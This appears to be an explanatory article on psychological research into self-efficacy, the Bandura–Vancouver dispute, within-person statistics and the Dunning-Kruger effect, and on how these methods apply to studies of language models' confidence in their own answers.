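# What psychology's disputes over self-efficacy and performance imply for AI models' reports of their own ability

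## Self-efficacy, self-report and the two levels of comparison

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out a particular task to a given standard. The psychologist Albert Bandura introduced the term in 1977, and Maddux and Kleiman, in *Self-Efficacy*, count it among the most researched ideas in psychology. Much of the interest comes from the finding that people who expect to do well at a task do better at it, on average, than people who expect to do badly. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether the belief itself improves performance or mostly reflects how earlier attempts went. A related dispute concerns the Dunning-Kruger effect, the claim that the least able people overrate themselves the most.

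Researchers now put similar questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask a model whether it can do a task, or how likely its answer is to be right, and compare the reply with the model's performance. Many of these studies borrow their measures and statistics from psychology and can go wrong in the same ways.

### What the term covers

Bandura (1982), in *Self-efficacy mechanism in human agency*, described perceived self-efficacy as a judgment of how well one can carry out the actions that "prospective situations" call for. The judgment is therefore about something the person has yet to do. It is also more about using skills than having them. In 1986, Bandura wrote of "what one can do with whatever skills one possesses" (quoted in Lancaster University's *Self-efficacy*). For example, a violinist who knows a concerto thoroughly has low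 self-efficacy for the concert if she doubts that she can get through it in front of an audience.

Self-esteem differs from self-efficacy because it concerns how much people like themselves and whether they think they are worthwhile. Someone who does not care about sport can have very low self-efficacy for tennis without losing any self-esteem. Psychologists also separate self-efficacy for a task from general self-efficacy, which they measure with broad items such as "I can usually handle whatever comes my way." Maddux and Kleiman object that this combines beliefs that vary from one domain to another. On a task-specific scale for dieting, people might instead rate how sure they are that they could keep to the diet on vacation, when bored, or when nobody else at the table is dieting. According to Maddux and Kleiman, most studies find that task-specific scales predict behaviour better than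 general ones.

Confidence is a stated probability or rating that one's answer is, or will be, correct. Before the attempt, it is close to self-efficacy. Afterwards, it is an assessment of finished work. A student who has just solved an equation can look at her solution, remember where she hesitated and put her chance of being right at 80%, using information she didn't have before she started. This distinction matters for language models because most studies of their confidence measure it only after the model has answered.

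### The correlation that made the idea influential

Stajkovic and Luthans (1998), in *Self-Efficacy and Work-Related Performance*, pooled 157 correlations from 114 studies with 21,616 participants. Correlations run from −1 to +1, and the weighted average here was +.38, which is respectable for a psychological measure. The square of .38 is about .14, so about 14% of the variation in performance goes along with variation in self-efficacy. If both measures follow bell curves, the more confident of two randomly chosen workers will also be the better performer in about 62% of pairs. The individual correlations varied significantly around the average, so .38 should not be read as a constant. Stajkovic and Luthans then sorted the correlations by the complexity of the task and by whether the study took place in a laboratory or a workplace.

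A correlation between self-efficacy and performance does not show that belief causes performance. Belief may improve performance by making people try harder and give up later. But success also raises confidence. In a basketball study that Maddux and Kleiman describe, the players who sank more foul shots gained more self-efficacy afterwards. A third factor, such as ability or experience, can also raise both. A good mathematician expects to do well at mathematics and does, but the expectation need not contribute to the result.

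One way to control for ability is to compare people of equal ability. Maddux and Kleiman report a 1984 study by Collins that did roughly this with difficult mathematics problems. Among students of average ability, those with weak self-efficacy solved about 25% of the problems and those with strong self-efficacy about 45%. Among students of above-average ability, the figures were about 65% and 75%. Maddux and Kleiman attribute the difference to self-efficacy, which is more than the design can show. Students within an "average" band still differ in ability, and those near the top of it have good reason to be more confident. The students' beliefs were also their own, not assigned by an experimenter. The results make it less likely that ability alone explains the difference, but they don't rule that out.

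### Two people, six tests

All these results compare people with one another. A between-person comparison shows whether people who rate themselves higher perform better than others, while a within-person comparison shows whether the same person performs better when their self-rating is higher. The two comparisons can give opposite results, as a constructed example shows. Two people each take three tests, and before each one they rate their ability to do well from 1 to 10.

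| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A: self-rating | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Person A: score | 52 | 50 | 48 |
| Person B: self-rating | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Person B: score | 72 | 70 | 68 |

Across all six pairs of numbers, the correlation between self-rating and score is about +0.79. Within each person, however, the score falls two points for every step up in self-rating, a correlation of exactly −1. The overall correlation is positive because Person B has higher ratings and higher scores than Person A, and this difference outweighs the decline within each person. A researcher who saw only the overall figure might mistakenly advise both people to build up their confidence.

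The arithmetic is an old result. In 1950 the sociologist Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, set out how the correlations at different levels fit together. Rearranged, and with persons in place of the geographic areas in the original, the relation is:

r(total) = η₁η₂ · r(between) + √(1 − η₁²) · √(1 − η₂²) · r(within)

Here η₁² and η₂² are the shares of the variation in self-ratings and in scores that lie between persons. In the example these shares are 77% and 97%, so the between-person correlation gets a weight of 0.87 and the within-person correlation a weight of only 0.08. The between-person correlation is +1, because two averages always lie on a straight line, and the within-person correlation is −1, so the pooled correlation is 0.87 − 0.08 = 0.79. When people differ greatly from each other and only slightly from day to day, we can learn almost nothing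 from a pooled correlation about what happens within a person.

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the combined data disappears or changes direction inside the groups that make it up. It often leads people to commit the ecological fallacy, which is to infer something about individuals from a pattern among groups. Robinson demonstrated this fallacy with the 1930 United States census. Among people aged ten and over, 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born, which gives a correlation of +.118 between foreign birth and illiteracy. With the states as the units, the correlation was −.526, because states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Both correlations are correct, but the first describes individuals and the second describes states, so it would be wrong to infer from the second that immigrants were more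 likely to be literate than natives.

Psychology has the same problem one level down, where each person is the group and the occasions on which they are measured are its members. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, give the example of typing. Fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones because they have more practice, but any given typist makes more errors when she speeds up. Self-efficacy might follow the same pattern if people prepare less for a test they feel sure of. *An examination of the dynamic relationship between self-efficacy and performance* (2006) reported a negative within-person association between the two among people practising an air traffic control task.

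The two levels sometimes agree. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* points out that taller people are heavier and that a growing child gains weight along with height. The general requirement for agreement is ergodicity, a term from physics for the equivalence of averages over time and over a population. Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonergodicity and Simpson’s paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, state two conditions for it. Every individual must follow the same statistical model (homogeneity), and the process's statistical properties must stay the same over time (stationarity). At least one of these conditions usually fails when people learn, tire or differ in temperament.

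In real data, results across people can differ substantially from results within one person. Fisher and colleagues reanalysed six studies with repeated measurements. Averages agreed to some degree across the two levels, but the variance was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. Mistry and colleagues related brain activity to reaction time in 4,423 young people who had to press a button quickly but sometimes hold back. The associations across people differed widely from those across one person's trials, and some had the opposite sign.

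The right level of comparison depends on the question. An employer choosing between two applicants has a between-person question, and a coach wondering whether to encourage a player has a within-person one. The coach's question is also causal, and even a within-person correlation does not settle it, since a good night's rest may improve both a player's confidence and her performance. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, therefore recommend changing the supposed cause, preferably within individuals, and observing what follows.

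### Asking a language model about itself

A model's self-report is a statement it produces about its own ability or about the chance that its answer is right. Some studies ask for this report before the model has seen any question. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), models rated their skill from a description of the task, which is the closest of these reports to Bandura's self-efficacy. The ratings were comparatively unreliable predictors of success. Other studies show the model the particular task and then ask for a forecast. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked models to predict aspects of their own responses, such as whether a question would be difficult for them, and found that they generally did so poorly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025),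 models predicted whether they would succeed and, on tasks with many steps, were asked again along the way.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) observes that most earlier work measured confidence only after the model had answered. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the same models' estimates before and after answering, on 1,800 samples per subject area. The estimates made after answering tracked correctness better in nearly all settings, though the improvement was generally modest. A good result from a study that measures confidence only after the answer is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict its own success.

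The reply can take several forms:

- **A number.** *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked for confidence on a scale from 0% to 100% and recorded the probability that the model gave to each possible percentage. Some prompts presented the answer as the model's own and others as the user's, so that the effect of ownership could show.
- **A phrase.** In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models saw their earlier answer and chose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each standing for a tenth of the probability scale.
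- **A yes or no.** The method known as P(True) presents a fixed answer and asks whether it is true. The probability of a "true" reply then serves as the confidence.

These forms can disagree, even for one model and one answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tested this with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. It kept each answer fixed and asked the model separately for the probability that the answer was correct and the probability that it was incorrect. If the model's reports are coherent, the two probabilities add up to 100%. The study also had each model answer every question three more times and counted how often the new answers matched the original. Such agreement is often a useful signal of confidence, but it is a measure of behaviour, not a self-report.

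Researchers can also give models questionnaires written for people. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave each model the items one at a time in their original order, in Chinese and in English, over multiple independent runs. Researchers can present the broad items of a general self-efficacy scale in the same way, although it is unclear what "whatever comes my way" would refer to for a model.

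When the two levels of comparison are applied to AI, a model, meaning one version under one set of instructions, usually takes the place of the person. A between-model comparison tests whether models that rate themselves higher perform better than others, and a within-model comparison tests whether the same model performs better on the questions where its self-rating is higher. Models are imperfect substitutes for people because those from one developer often share training data and methods, which makes them more like siblings than strangers. Their self-descriptions may not be very individual either. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' answers to abstract questions about themselves had an average correlation of only +0.04 with their measured behaviour across nine measures, slightly lower than the +0.10 for the average of the other models' self-reports.

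An "occasion" can be a repeated run of the same question, where the replies differ only through the randomness with which the model picks its words. The model's parameters stay fixed after training, so nothing carries over between separate runs, and stationarity is much easier to achieve than with people. More often, the occasions are different questions. Some questions are harder than others for every model, so a model's reports can appear to track its own limits when they only track how hard the question is. In long tasks, by contrast, the earlier steps remain in the model's context, and Barkan and colleagues found that several leading models became more overconfident as such tasks went on.

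Finally, the sample size depends on the level of comparison. A study that asks six models 5,000 questions has plenty of data about each model, but only six cases for any claim about which kinds of model are overconfident. Assuming that models are alike is also no safer than assuming that people are, since one model's confidence may follow its accuracy closely while another's hardly changes.

Confidence can be accurate in two ways. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the rate of success, such as being right 80% of the time when saying 80%. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, whatever its overall level. A model that states 70% for every question and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all. A model that states 99% whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong discriminates perfectly but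 is badly overconfident if it often fails. Real models tend to fall between these cases. All the models that Barkan and colleagues tested were overconfident, yet for most of them, confidence separated the tasks they would complete from those they would fail better than chance.

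## Repeated measurements of the same people

Two theories of motivation are consistent with the correlation of +.38 that Stajkovic and Luthans found across people. They differ on what happens when a person becomes more confident. One predicts that the person will try harder, and the other that the person may ease off. Since 2001, psychologists have tried to decide between them by measuring the same people several times, and much of the dispute has been about how to analyse the results.

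### Two theories of effort

In social cognitive theory, Bandura's account of how people direct their own behaviour, confident people choose harder goals, stay committed to them and put in more effort. Bandura and the goal-setting researcher Edwin Locke defended the theory in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003), stressing that people create gaps between their performance and their goals as well as closing them. For example, a runner who covers ten kilometres in 50 minutes decides to aim for 47, then trains to make up the three minutes. As her confidence grows, she will accept a more ambitious target.

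In perceptual control theory, which William T. Powers set out in 1973, a person compares a perception of the current state with a goal and acts to reduce the difference, much as a thermostat does with temperature. Effort therefore depends on how large the person thinks the difference is, and self-efficacy can distort that estimate. Suppose a student wants 80 points on an exam and is ready for 65. If she thinks she is ready for 68, she sees 12 points still to gain, but if she thinks she is ready for 78, she sees only two and may stop studying too early.

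The psychologist Jeffrey Vancouver, Bandura's main opponent, points out in *Response to Bandura* that his theory and Bandura's both predict that confident people accept harder goals and that harder goals improve performance. The theories disagree about what confidence does once a person has settled on a goal. A study could therefore find that confidence has a positive effect when goals rise along with it and a negative effect when the goal stays constant, and both results would be consistent with the predictions the theories share.

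### Studies that followed the same people

Vancouver, Thompson and Williams (2001), in *The changing signs in the relationships among self-efficacy, personal goals, and performance*, had 56 undergraduates play repeated games of Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden pattern of colours from the feedback on each guess. The pattern changed from game to game. Players rated their self-efficacy higher after a good game, but higher ratings tended to precede worse games. Across players, Vancouver gives a positive correlation between average self-efficacy and average performance of +.54, which is higher than the usual figure.

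The players' personal goals showed the same odd pattern, with higher goals coming before worse games. Vancouver and his colleagues suspected that players were reporting the score they expected and calling it a goal. In a second study, with 185 undergraduates, they assigned the goals themselves, and harder goals improved performance. The goals that players reported for themselves still had a negative relation to performance, so Vancouver concluded that this relation was probably spurious. That conclusion is reasonable, but it raises doubt about the main finding, because if a self-reported goal can have a spurious negative correlation with the next score in this design, a self-efficacy rating can too. Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues later used laboratory manipulation to test whether self-efficacy was the cause, in *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance*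 (2002).

Vancouver and Kendall (2006), in *When self-efficacy negatively relates to motivation and performance in a learning context*, gave 63 undergraduates questionnaires before each of five exams. Students with higher average self-efficacy did better than their classmates. But when a student's self-efficacy was higher than usual for that student, their motivation, including the time they planned to spend studying, and their exam grade tended to be lower.

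The within-student result for study time deserves more trust than the one for grades. Study time was the purpose of the research, and Vancouver reports that the negative relation remained when he repeated the analysis in newer software. He had not planned to look at grades until a reviewer asked. Only two of the paper's 25 statistical models used self-efficacy to predict grades, and only the one that controlled for goals gave a significant result, with a p-value of .046. In the newer software it was .051. Vancouver rightly calls it silly to make much of this change, since the size of the effect stayed the same, but .046 was already weak evidence.

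The wording of the question also affects how to interpret the study. Students estimated the grade they would get if they took the exam immediately, generally two days early. Vancouver chose this wording because a forecast for the actual day would include the benefit of studying still to come. But a student who has already finished the reading will give a higher estimate and have less left to study, even if she isn't complacent. The estimate also differs from self-efficacy in Bandura's sense. A student who expects a C today may be quite sure that she can get an A on exam day, and according to social cognitive theory, this second belief should keep her working.

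In Gillian Yeo and Andrew Neal's air traffic control study, *An examination of the dynamic relationship between self-efficacy and performance*, self-efficacy was negatively associated with performance within individuals, but participants with higher average self-efficacy performed better. The effects also changed with practice. Vancouver concludes from this that an analysis can miss the negative relation if it doesn't account for learning.

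Richard, Diefendorff and Martin (2006), in *Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation*, used both settings, with exams in one study and a computerised learning task in the other. In both, better performance predicted higher self-efficacy afterwards, but higher self-efficacy did not predict better performance. This counts against social cognitive theory but only weakly supports perceptual control theory, which predicts a negative relation rather than just the absence of a positive one.

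### Bandura's objections and the replies

In their 2003 paper, Bandura and Locke argued that nine meta-analyses and a large literature on goal setting contradict the idea that self-belief is harmful. By one count, more than 93% of studies that compare people with one another find a positive correlation between self-efficacy and performance. But the Mastermind players also showed a positive correlation across people, so more results of that kind cannot show whether a person performs better or worse when their confidence rises.

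Bandura returned to the subject in 2012 with a guest editorial in the *Journal of Management*, which listed 20 deficiencies in four papers by Vancouver and his co-authors. Vancouver considers 15 of them false or mostly false and the other five true but trivial. Several concern Mastermind, which Bandura saw as a guessing game. If the result depends on luck, players have no ability of their own to assess. Vancouver answers that some players are consistently better than others, which could not happen in a game of pure chance, and that he and his colleagues excluded games solved on the first guess. The correlation of +.54 supports him. Bandura also complained that the games do not build on each other, so players have little chance to improve. Vancouver replies that self-efficacy theory was never limited to tasks people learn step by step. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but a result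 from short, disconnected games may still not apply to a student working through a year of mathematics.

The most important objection is that good performers become confident and also tend to perform well again. Researchers who compare people therefore often control for an earlier score. According to Vancouver, the relation between self-efficacy and later performance then typically becomes negligible. Bandura objects that earlier self-efficacy helped produce the earlier score, so controlling for that score removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure.

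A hypothetical example shows how serious this can be. Suppose that ability, belief and luck each account for a third of the variation in scores, and that ability and belief are unrelated. Belief then has a real effect on both a first and a second test. But among people with the same first score, the more confident ones are on average less able, because confidence contributed more to their scores. They will therefore do less well on the second test than their confidence alone would suggest. As a result, controlling for the first score cuts the estimated effect of belief exactly in half.

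Bandura's remedy is to control for only part of the earlier score. The researcher predicts past performance from past self-efficacy and uses the residual, the part that self-efficacy doesn't predict, as the control. *Why Residuals Are Important in the Self-Efficacy-Performance Relationship Analysis* (2019) used this method on data from 12 cycling sessions. Vancouver objects that the procedure presupposes the answer, because it attributes to belief everything that earlier belief and earlier performance have in common, even if both simply reflect ability. For example, it would credit a swimmer's speed to her confidence even if she were confident only because she was already fast.

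Vancouver accepts that Bandura's argument about past performance could be correct, though he thinks ability itself is a more likely cause of performance than belief in that ability. When researchers only compare different people, each side can choose the correction that suits its theory, so Vancouver studied the same people repeatedly. A stable ability cannot explain why someone does better on one occasion than on another. If ability changes with practice, researchers can control for the trend over time, and Vancouver sees generally no reason to control for past performance too.

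### Whether easing off is harmful

Bandura called the supposed negative effects of self-efficacy "self-debilitating". Vancouver replied in the same journal, as did Yeo and Neal (2013) in *Revisiting the functional properties of self-efficacy*. Beck and Schmidt (2015), in *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive*, report that both replies defended the methods and denied that a negative correlation between self-efficacy and performance means the belief is harmful. For example, someone who eases off on one task may be saving time for another.

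The argument depends on diminishing returns. Suppose the first hour of study for an exam adds ten points, the second six, the third three and the fourth one. A student with two exams and four hours gains 20 points by spending all four on one exam and 32 by dividing them equally. If she feels sure of the first exam after two hours and switches to the second, her confidence lowers her score on the first by four points but raises her total by 12. A study that recorded only the first exam would find a negative effect of self-efficacy and miss the benefit.

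Beck and Schmidt looked for this pattern in people taking a mathematics test, letting their self-efficacy vary naturally. People spent less time and effort when they felt more confident, most clearly when time was short. In that condition, moderate amounts of time and effort went with the best overall performance. Greater confidence could therefore improve performance by reducing excessive effort to a moderate level, or worsen it by reducing moderate effort too far.

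The amount of feedback may matter as well. Beattie, Woodman and colleagues (2015), in *The role of performance feedback on the self-efficacy performance relationship*, tested 87 people with little experience of driving games. Each drove seven two-lap trials in a simulator. After each trial, they gave the time they thought they could achieve next and how confident they were of achieving it, from 0 to 100%. One group saw only their latest time, while the other had practised on the same track and was also reminded of their best practice time. After controls for the trial number and the previous time, each additional percentage point of confidence went with a time 0.08 seconds slower.

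Beattie and colleagues asked drivers to predict their race times, so a lower answer meant more confidence. For these predictions, they report a nonsignificant coefficient of +.09 in the low-feedback group and a significant −.29 in the high-feedback group. They interpret the −.29 as a benefit of self-efficacy, since a lower race time is better. But if they analyzed the answers as drivers gave them, −.29 would mean that a driver who predicted a faster time drove more slowly, which is the opposite of their conclusion. Their second study avoids this ambiguity by asking how many seconds drivers could take off a baseline time, and they report that it also supports a positive effect when feedback is plentiful.

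### Sitzmann and Yeo's meta-analysis

By 2013 there were enough repeated-measures studies to combine. According to Beattie and colleagues, the 38 published and unpublished studies in the resulting meta-analysis divided evenly: a third found a negative effect of self-efficacy on performance, a third a positive one and a third none. Sitzmann and Yeo (2013), in *A Meta‐Analytic Investigation of the Within‐Person Self‐Efficacy Domain*, reported these averages, which are corrected correlations:

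| Within-person relation | Before controlling for the time trend | After controlling for it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy and later performance | .23 | .06 |
| Past performance and later self-efficacy | .40 | .30 |

The value of .06 was not statistically significant. Sitzmann and Yeo concluded that the original .23 was spurious and that self-efficacy is mainly a product of past performance.

A time trend could have this effect. Someone learning to type gets faster and more confident every week, so speed and confidence will correlate even if confidence contributes nothing to speed. The trends need not be strong. If self-efficacy and performance each had a correlation of about .43 with trial number, controlling for trial number would be enough to reduce the correlation between them from .23 to .06.

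Controlling for the trend raises a problem similar to the one Bandura identified with controlling for past performance. The typist may improve partly because her growing confidence keeps her practising. If so, the trend contains some of self-efficacy's effect, and controlling for the trend removes that part of the effect. So "spurious" is too strong a word. The statistics show that people perform hardly any better on occasions when they are more confident than their own trend predicts than they do on other occasions, but not why the trend itself goes up.

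The results also give little support to a general negative effect. Across the conditions that Sitzmann and Yeo examined, such as types of task and method, the average relation between self-efficacy and later performance ranged from −.02 to .33, so no set of conditions produced a clearly negative average. The relation between past performance and self-efficacy ranged from .18 to .52, and it was the stronger of the two even under the conditions most favourable to self-efficacy. The individual studies that found a negative effect may reflect chance, problems with the analysis, or real circumstances in which people ease off.

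The comparison of .40 with .23 is weaker evidence about causes than it seems. When people rate themselves, they usually have some idea of how the last attempt went, but the next attempt depends on luck, sleep and the questions that happen to come up. Ratings can therefore correlate more strongly with past performance than with future performance even if belief affects performance. The strength of the first correlation shows that people learn from their results, which both theories predict.

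In *Computational Model of Self-Efficacy's Various Effects on Performance*, Vancouver and Purl (2017) tried to explain the mixed findings, both positive and negative, with a single mathematical model. Vancouver had earlier complained that theories stated only in words are too limited. If confidence can raise people's goals and also reduce the effort they put into them, neither camp can predict which effect will prevail without specifying how large each one is.

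### The order of measurement

Research on schools and universities has mostly used longer intervals and a different method, the cross-lagged panel model. Researchers measure self-efficacy and grades at least twice, then predict each later measure from both earlier ones. If early grades predict later self-efficacy better than early self-efficacy predicts later grades, they conclude that grades are the stronger influence.

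Talsma, Norris and Schuz (2019), in *Self-efficacy and academic performance*, showed that whether self-efficacy or performance appears to have the stronger influence depends on the order of measurement. Earlier modelling had found that each influenced the other, with performance having the stronger effect, but all the studies behind it had measured self-efficacy before performance at each wave. When Talsma and colleagues combined studies that measured performance first, they again found influences in both directions, but self-efficacy had the stronger effect.

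The order of measurement makes the reversal understandable. When self-efficacy is measured first, a student rates herself, takes a test, rates herself again and takes another test. The first test comes immediately before the second rating, so its influence has little time to fade. The first rating is separated from the second test by the first test and the second rating, and the model also controls for the first test, which the first rating may already have influenced. This is another form of Bandura's objection about past performance. When the test comes first, the advantage switches to the rating. The first rating now comes immediately before the second test, while the first test has to predict the second rating after the model controls for the first rating.

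Neither order gives a neutral measure of which influence is stronger. This problem affects the repeated-trial studies in Sitzmann and Yeo's analysis less if each rating falls directly between two performances, one step from each. In educational research, the problem is one of several still in dispute. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Chicken‑Egg Conundrums*, discuss the same question for academic self-concept, a student's broader view of their own competence, and describe disagreements about how far apart waves should be and whether the model should allow effects within a wave. Methodologists have also argued for random intercepts, which give each student a separate baseline and so separate lasting differences between students from changes within them. Vancouver tried to do the same through the design of his studies.

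### A negative correlation without any effect

Studying changes around a person's own average can also produce a negative correlation between self-efficacy and the next score, even when confidence has no effect on that score. The derivation below illustrates this with artificial assumptions and is not a reanalysis of any study.

Suppose a student takes T exams and her scores vary around a constant level only by luck. Before each exam after the first, she expects to repeat her last score, so her self-efficacy rating equals that score. To examine changes within the student, a researcher subtracts her average score from each score and her average rating from each rating, which is called centring.

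Differences from an average always add up to zero. If her five scores average 70 and the first is 78, the other four must average 68. The first score is eight points above her average, so the remaining ones are on average two points below it. She goes into the second exam with unusually high confidence and will, on average, get a lower score, although the confidence did nothing. In general, a score that lies d points above the average is followed by one that lies d/(T − 1) points below it. If σ² is the variance of the original scores, the correlation between two centred scores is:

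r = (−σ²/T) ÷ (σ²(1 − 1/T)) = −1/(T − 1)

For five exams, the correlation is −0.25, based on four pairs of ratings and scores, because the student has no earlier score to copy before the first exam. If the student also gives a rating before the first exam, and these first ratings vary as much as the later ones, there are five pairs and the correlation is −0.20.

Econometricians know the problem as Nickell bias, after the economist Stephen Nickell. It affects short panels, which are data sets with many people but few measurements of each. Recruiting more people does not reduce the bias, because every additional person contributes the same distortion. More measurements per person do reduce it. The following figures show the correlation that would appear if confidence had no effect, leaving out any rating before the first score:

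| Scores per person | Rating copies the last score | Rating correlates .40 with the last score | Rating copies the last score, and the analysis removes a separate trend for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| 7 | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.33 |
| 12 | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| 20 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.11 |

The third column is more realistic than the second because people do not copy their last score exactly. The last column shows that controlling for time by fitting a separate trend line to each person doubles the bias. Removing one trend shared by everybody leaves the bias practically unchanged.

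The most obvious candidate among the published results is a reanalysis of the five-exam data in Bandura's 2012 editorial. As Vancouver describes it, the reanalysis found that higher past scores predicted lower later ones. Vancouver suggested that good results raised students' confidence, which then lowered their next result, but he expected this indirect effect to be small. If the reanalysis compared students with their own averages, the arithmetic above would produce a negative relation on its own.

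Vancouver and Kendall's exam-grade result is vulnerable to the same bias. With five exams and a moderate link between past grades and self-efficacy, the bias would be about −0.08 to −0.10, and the evidence for a negative effect was already borderline. Their finding on study time is safer, because planned study time is a different quantity from the grades that shaped the students' confidence. In the Mastermind study, the bias could have contributed to the negative correlations for both self-efficacy and self-reported goals. It would explain why reported goals seemed to hurt performance even though assigned goals improved it.

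The bias can also hide a positive effect. Richard and colleagues might have missed a small benefit of self-efficacy in their classroom study if there were only a few exams. Sitzmann and Yeo's average of .06 would be too low if many of the studies behind it were short and compared people with their own averages.

Controlling for the previous score solves the problem as long as ratings don't depend on any earlier scores. The bias then affects the coefficient for the previous score but not the one for self-efficacy. This makes the drivers' result for percentage confidence harder to dismiss, because Beattie and colleagues controlled for each driver's previous time. It also qualifies Vancouver's advice that within-person studies seldom need such a control. But if Bandura is right, the control removes part of self-efficacy's effect.

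Real scores are also less independent than the derivation assumes. A student who understands the second half of a course better than the first will do well on several exams in a row, and her confidence will rise with her scores. This pushes the correlation upwards and may cancel or outweigh the negative bias. The sign of a within-person correlation in a short study is therefore poor evidence of how confidence affects performance, unless the analysis accounts for both problems.

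The same arithmetic applies to a language model that rates itself at each step of a long task, if its context includes the results of earlier steps and researchers compare each rating with the average for that run. Separate runs avoid the problem because nothing carries over between them.

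## Self-estimates set against test scores: the Dunning-Kruger dispute

Luck can produce a negative correlation when researchers measure changes from a person's own average, and also when they subtract a test score from a self-estimate. This difference is a gap score, and psychologists read a positive gap as overconfidence. The Dunning-Kruger effect starts from the observation that people with low scores have the largest gaps. Researchers have since claimed to find the effect in language models too.

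The term "Dunning-Kruger effect" covers three separate claims. The first is that low scorers overestimate themselves more than high scorers do. The second is that low scorers have poorer insight, meaning they are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The third, and most famous, is that this poor insight causes the overestimation.

Two students can be equally bad at noticing their mistakes and still overestimate their scores by very different amounts. Suppose all students recognise every answer they got right but overlook 60% of their mistakes. A student with 15 mistakes will overestimate her score by nine points, and a student with three mistakes by about two. A student with a perfect score has no wrong answers to mistake for right ones, as noted on the psychology blog Replication Index.

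### Four tests at Cornell

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested undergraduates at Cornell University. In the first study, 65 students rated 30 jokes and scored higher the closer their ratings were to those of professional comedians. Another 45 students answered 20 logic questions from a law school admissions guide, and 84 answered 20 grammar questions. In the last study, 140 students attempted ten Wason selection problems, which involve choosing which cards to turn over to check a rule. After each test, students ranked themselves against their peers on a percentile scale, with 50 as average. In every study except the one on humour, they also estimated how many answers they had right.

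In the humour study, the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average and put their ability at the 58th. The other three tests gave these averages:

| | Logic | Grammar | Card problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter: percentile on the test | 12 | 10 | 13 |
| Bottom quarter: estimated percentile | 62 | 61 | 53 |
| Bottom quarter: right answers | 9.6 of 20 | 9.2 of 20 | 0.3 of 10 |
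| Bottom quarter: estimated right answers | 14.2 | 12.9 | 5.5 |
| Top quarter: percentile on the test | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Top quarter: estimated percentile | 68 | 70 | 79 |
| Top quarter: right answers | 16.9 of 20 | 16.4 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Top quarter: estimated right answers | 14.0 | 16.9 | just under 9 |

Kruger and Dunning argued that low scorers misjudged their own performance because of a "dual burden". Writing a grammatical sentence takes the same knowledge as noticing an ungrammatical one, so people who lack it make mistakes and fail to see them. They argued that high scorers underrate their rank because they assume their classmates found the test as easy as they did. After students graded the same five classmates' grammar tests, those in the top quarter raised their estimates of their own rank, but those in the bottom quarter did not change theirs significantly.

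From the start, Kruger and Dunning expected the effect only where knowing how to do something is much the same as knowing how to judge it. A golfer who knows the theory but plays badly can still see that her shot went wrong. Nor did they expect it in tasks that most people know they can't do, such as translating Slovenian proverbs.

### How luck produces larger gaps

Suppose two students each have an ability of 60 points and expect to score 60. One has bad luck and gets 52, while the other has good luck and gets 68. The low scorer appears to have overestimated herself by eight points and the high scorer to have underestimated himself by eight, although they know their own ability equally well. Overestimation is calculated here as the expected score minus the actual score, so bad luck that lowers a student's score also raises her apparent overestimation.

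The size of this effect follows from a simple model:

score = ability + luck

self-estimate = a + c × ability + noise

Here a is a constant, and c is the number of points by which the self-estimate rises for each additional point of ability. Luck and noise have nothing to do with ability or with each other. The slope of the self-estimate on the score is their covariance divided by the variance of the scores. Since ability is the only thing the two have in common, this slope is c times the variance of ability, divided by the variance of the scores. The ratio of those two variances is the reliability of the test, R, so the slope is cR. The slope of the score on itself is 1, which leaves:

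slope of the gap on the score = cR − 1

If people know their own ability perfectly, c is 1, and with a test reliability of 0.7 the slope is −0.3. People who score 20 points below the mean have abilities that average only 14 points below it. Their self-estimates also average 14 points below the mean, so they appear six points more overconfident than the average person. If self-estimates are random, c is 0 and the slope is −1, so each point lost on the test adds, on average, one point to the gap between self-estimate and score.

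What psychologists want to know is how overconfidence changes with ability, and that slope is c − 1. The table shows how far the observed slope departs from it:

| Self-knowledge | Slope on ability | Slope on score, R = 0.9 | Slope on score, R = 0.7 | Slope on score, R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| c = 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.55 | −0.65 | −0.75 |
| c = 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

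Luck accounts for the whole slope when people know their ability perfectly and for none of it when their self-estimates are random. Critics of the Dunning-Kruger effect often use "regression to the mean" for both cases, which is one reason the label has caused confusion. Luck in the scores is a defect of the test, whereas a c below 1 means that people's self-estimates follow their ability only weakly. The argument over whether the effect is real is partly about whether to count that weak link as an artifact or a finding.

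Self-estimates on the logic test were nearly random relative to actual scores, with correlations of only .05 to .19. The bottom quarter thought they had 14.2 answers right and the top quarter thought they had 14.0. The class's average estimate almost exactly matched its average score. Low scorers greatly overestimated their scores because they gave about the same estimates as nearly everyone else.

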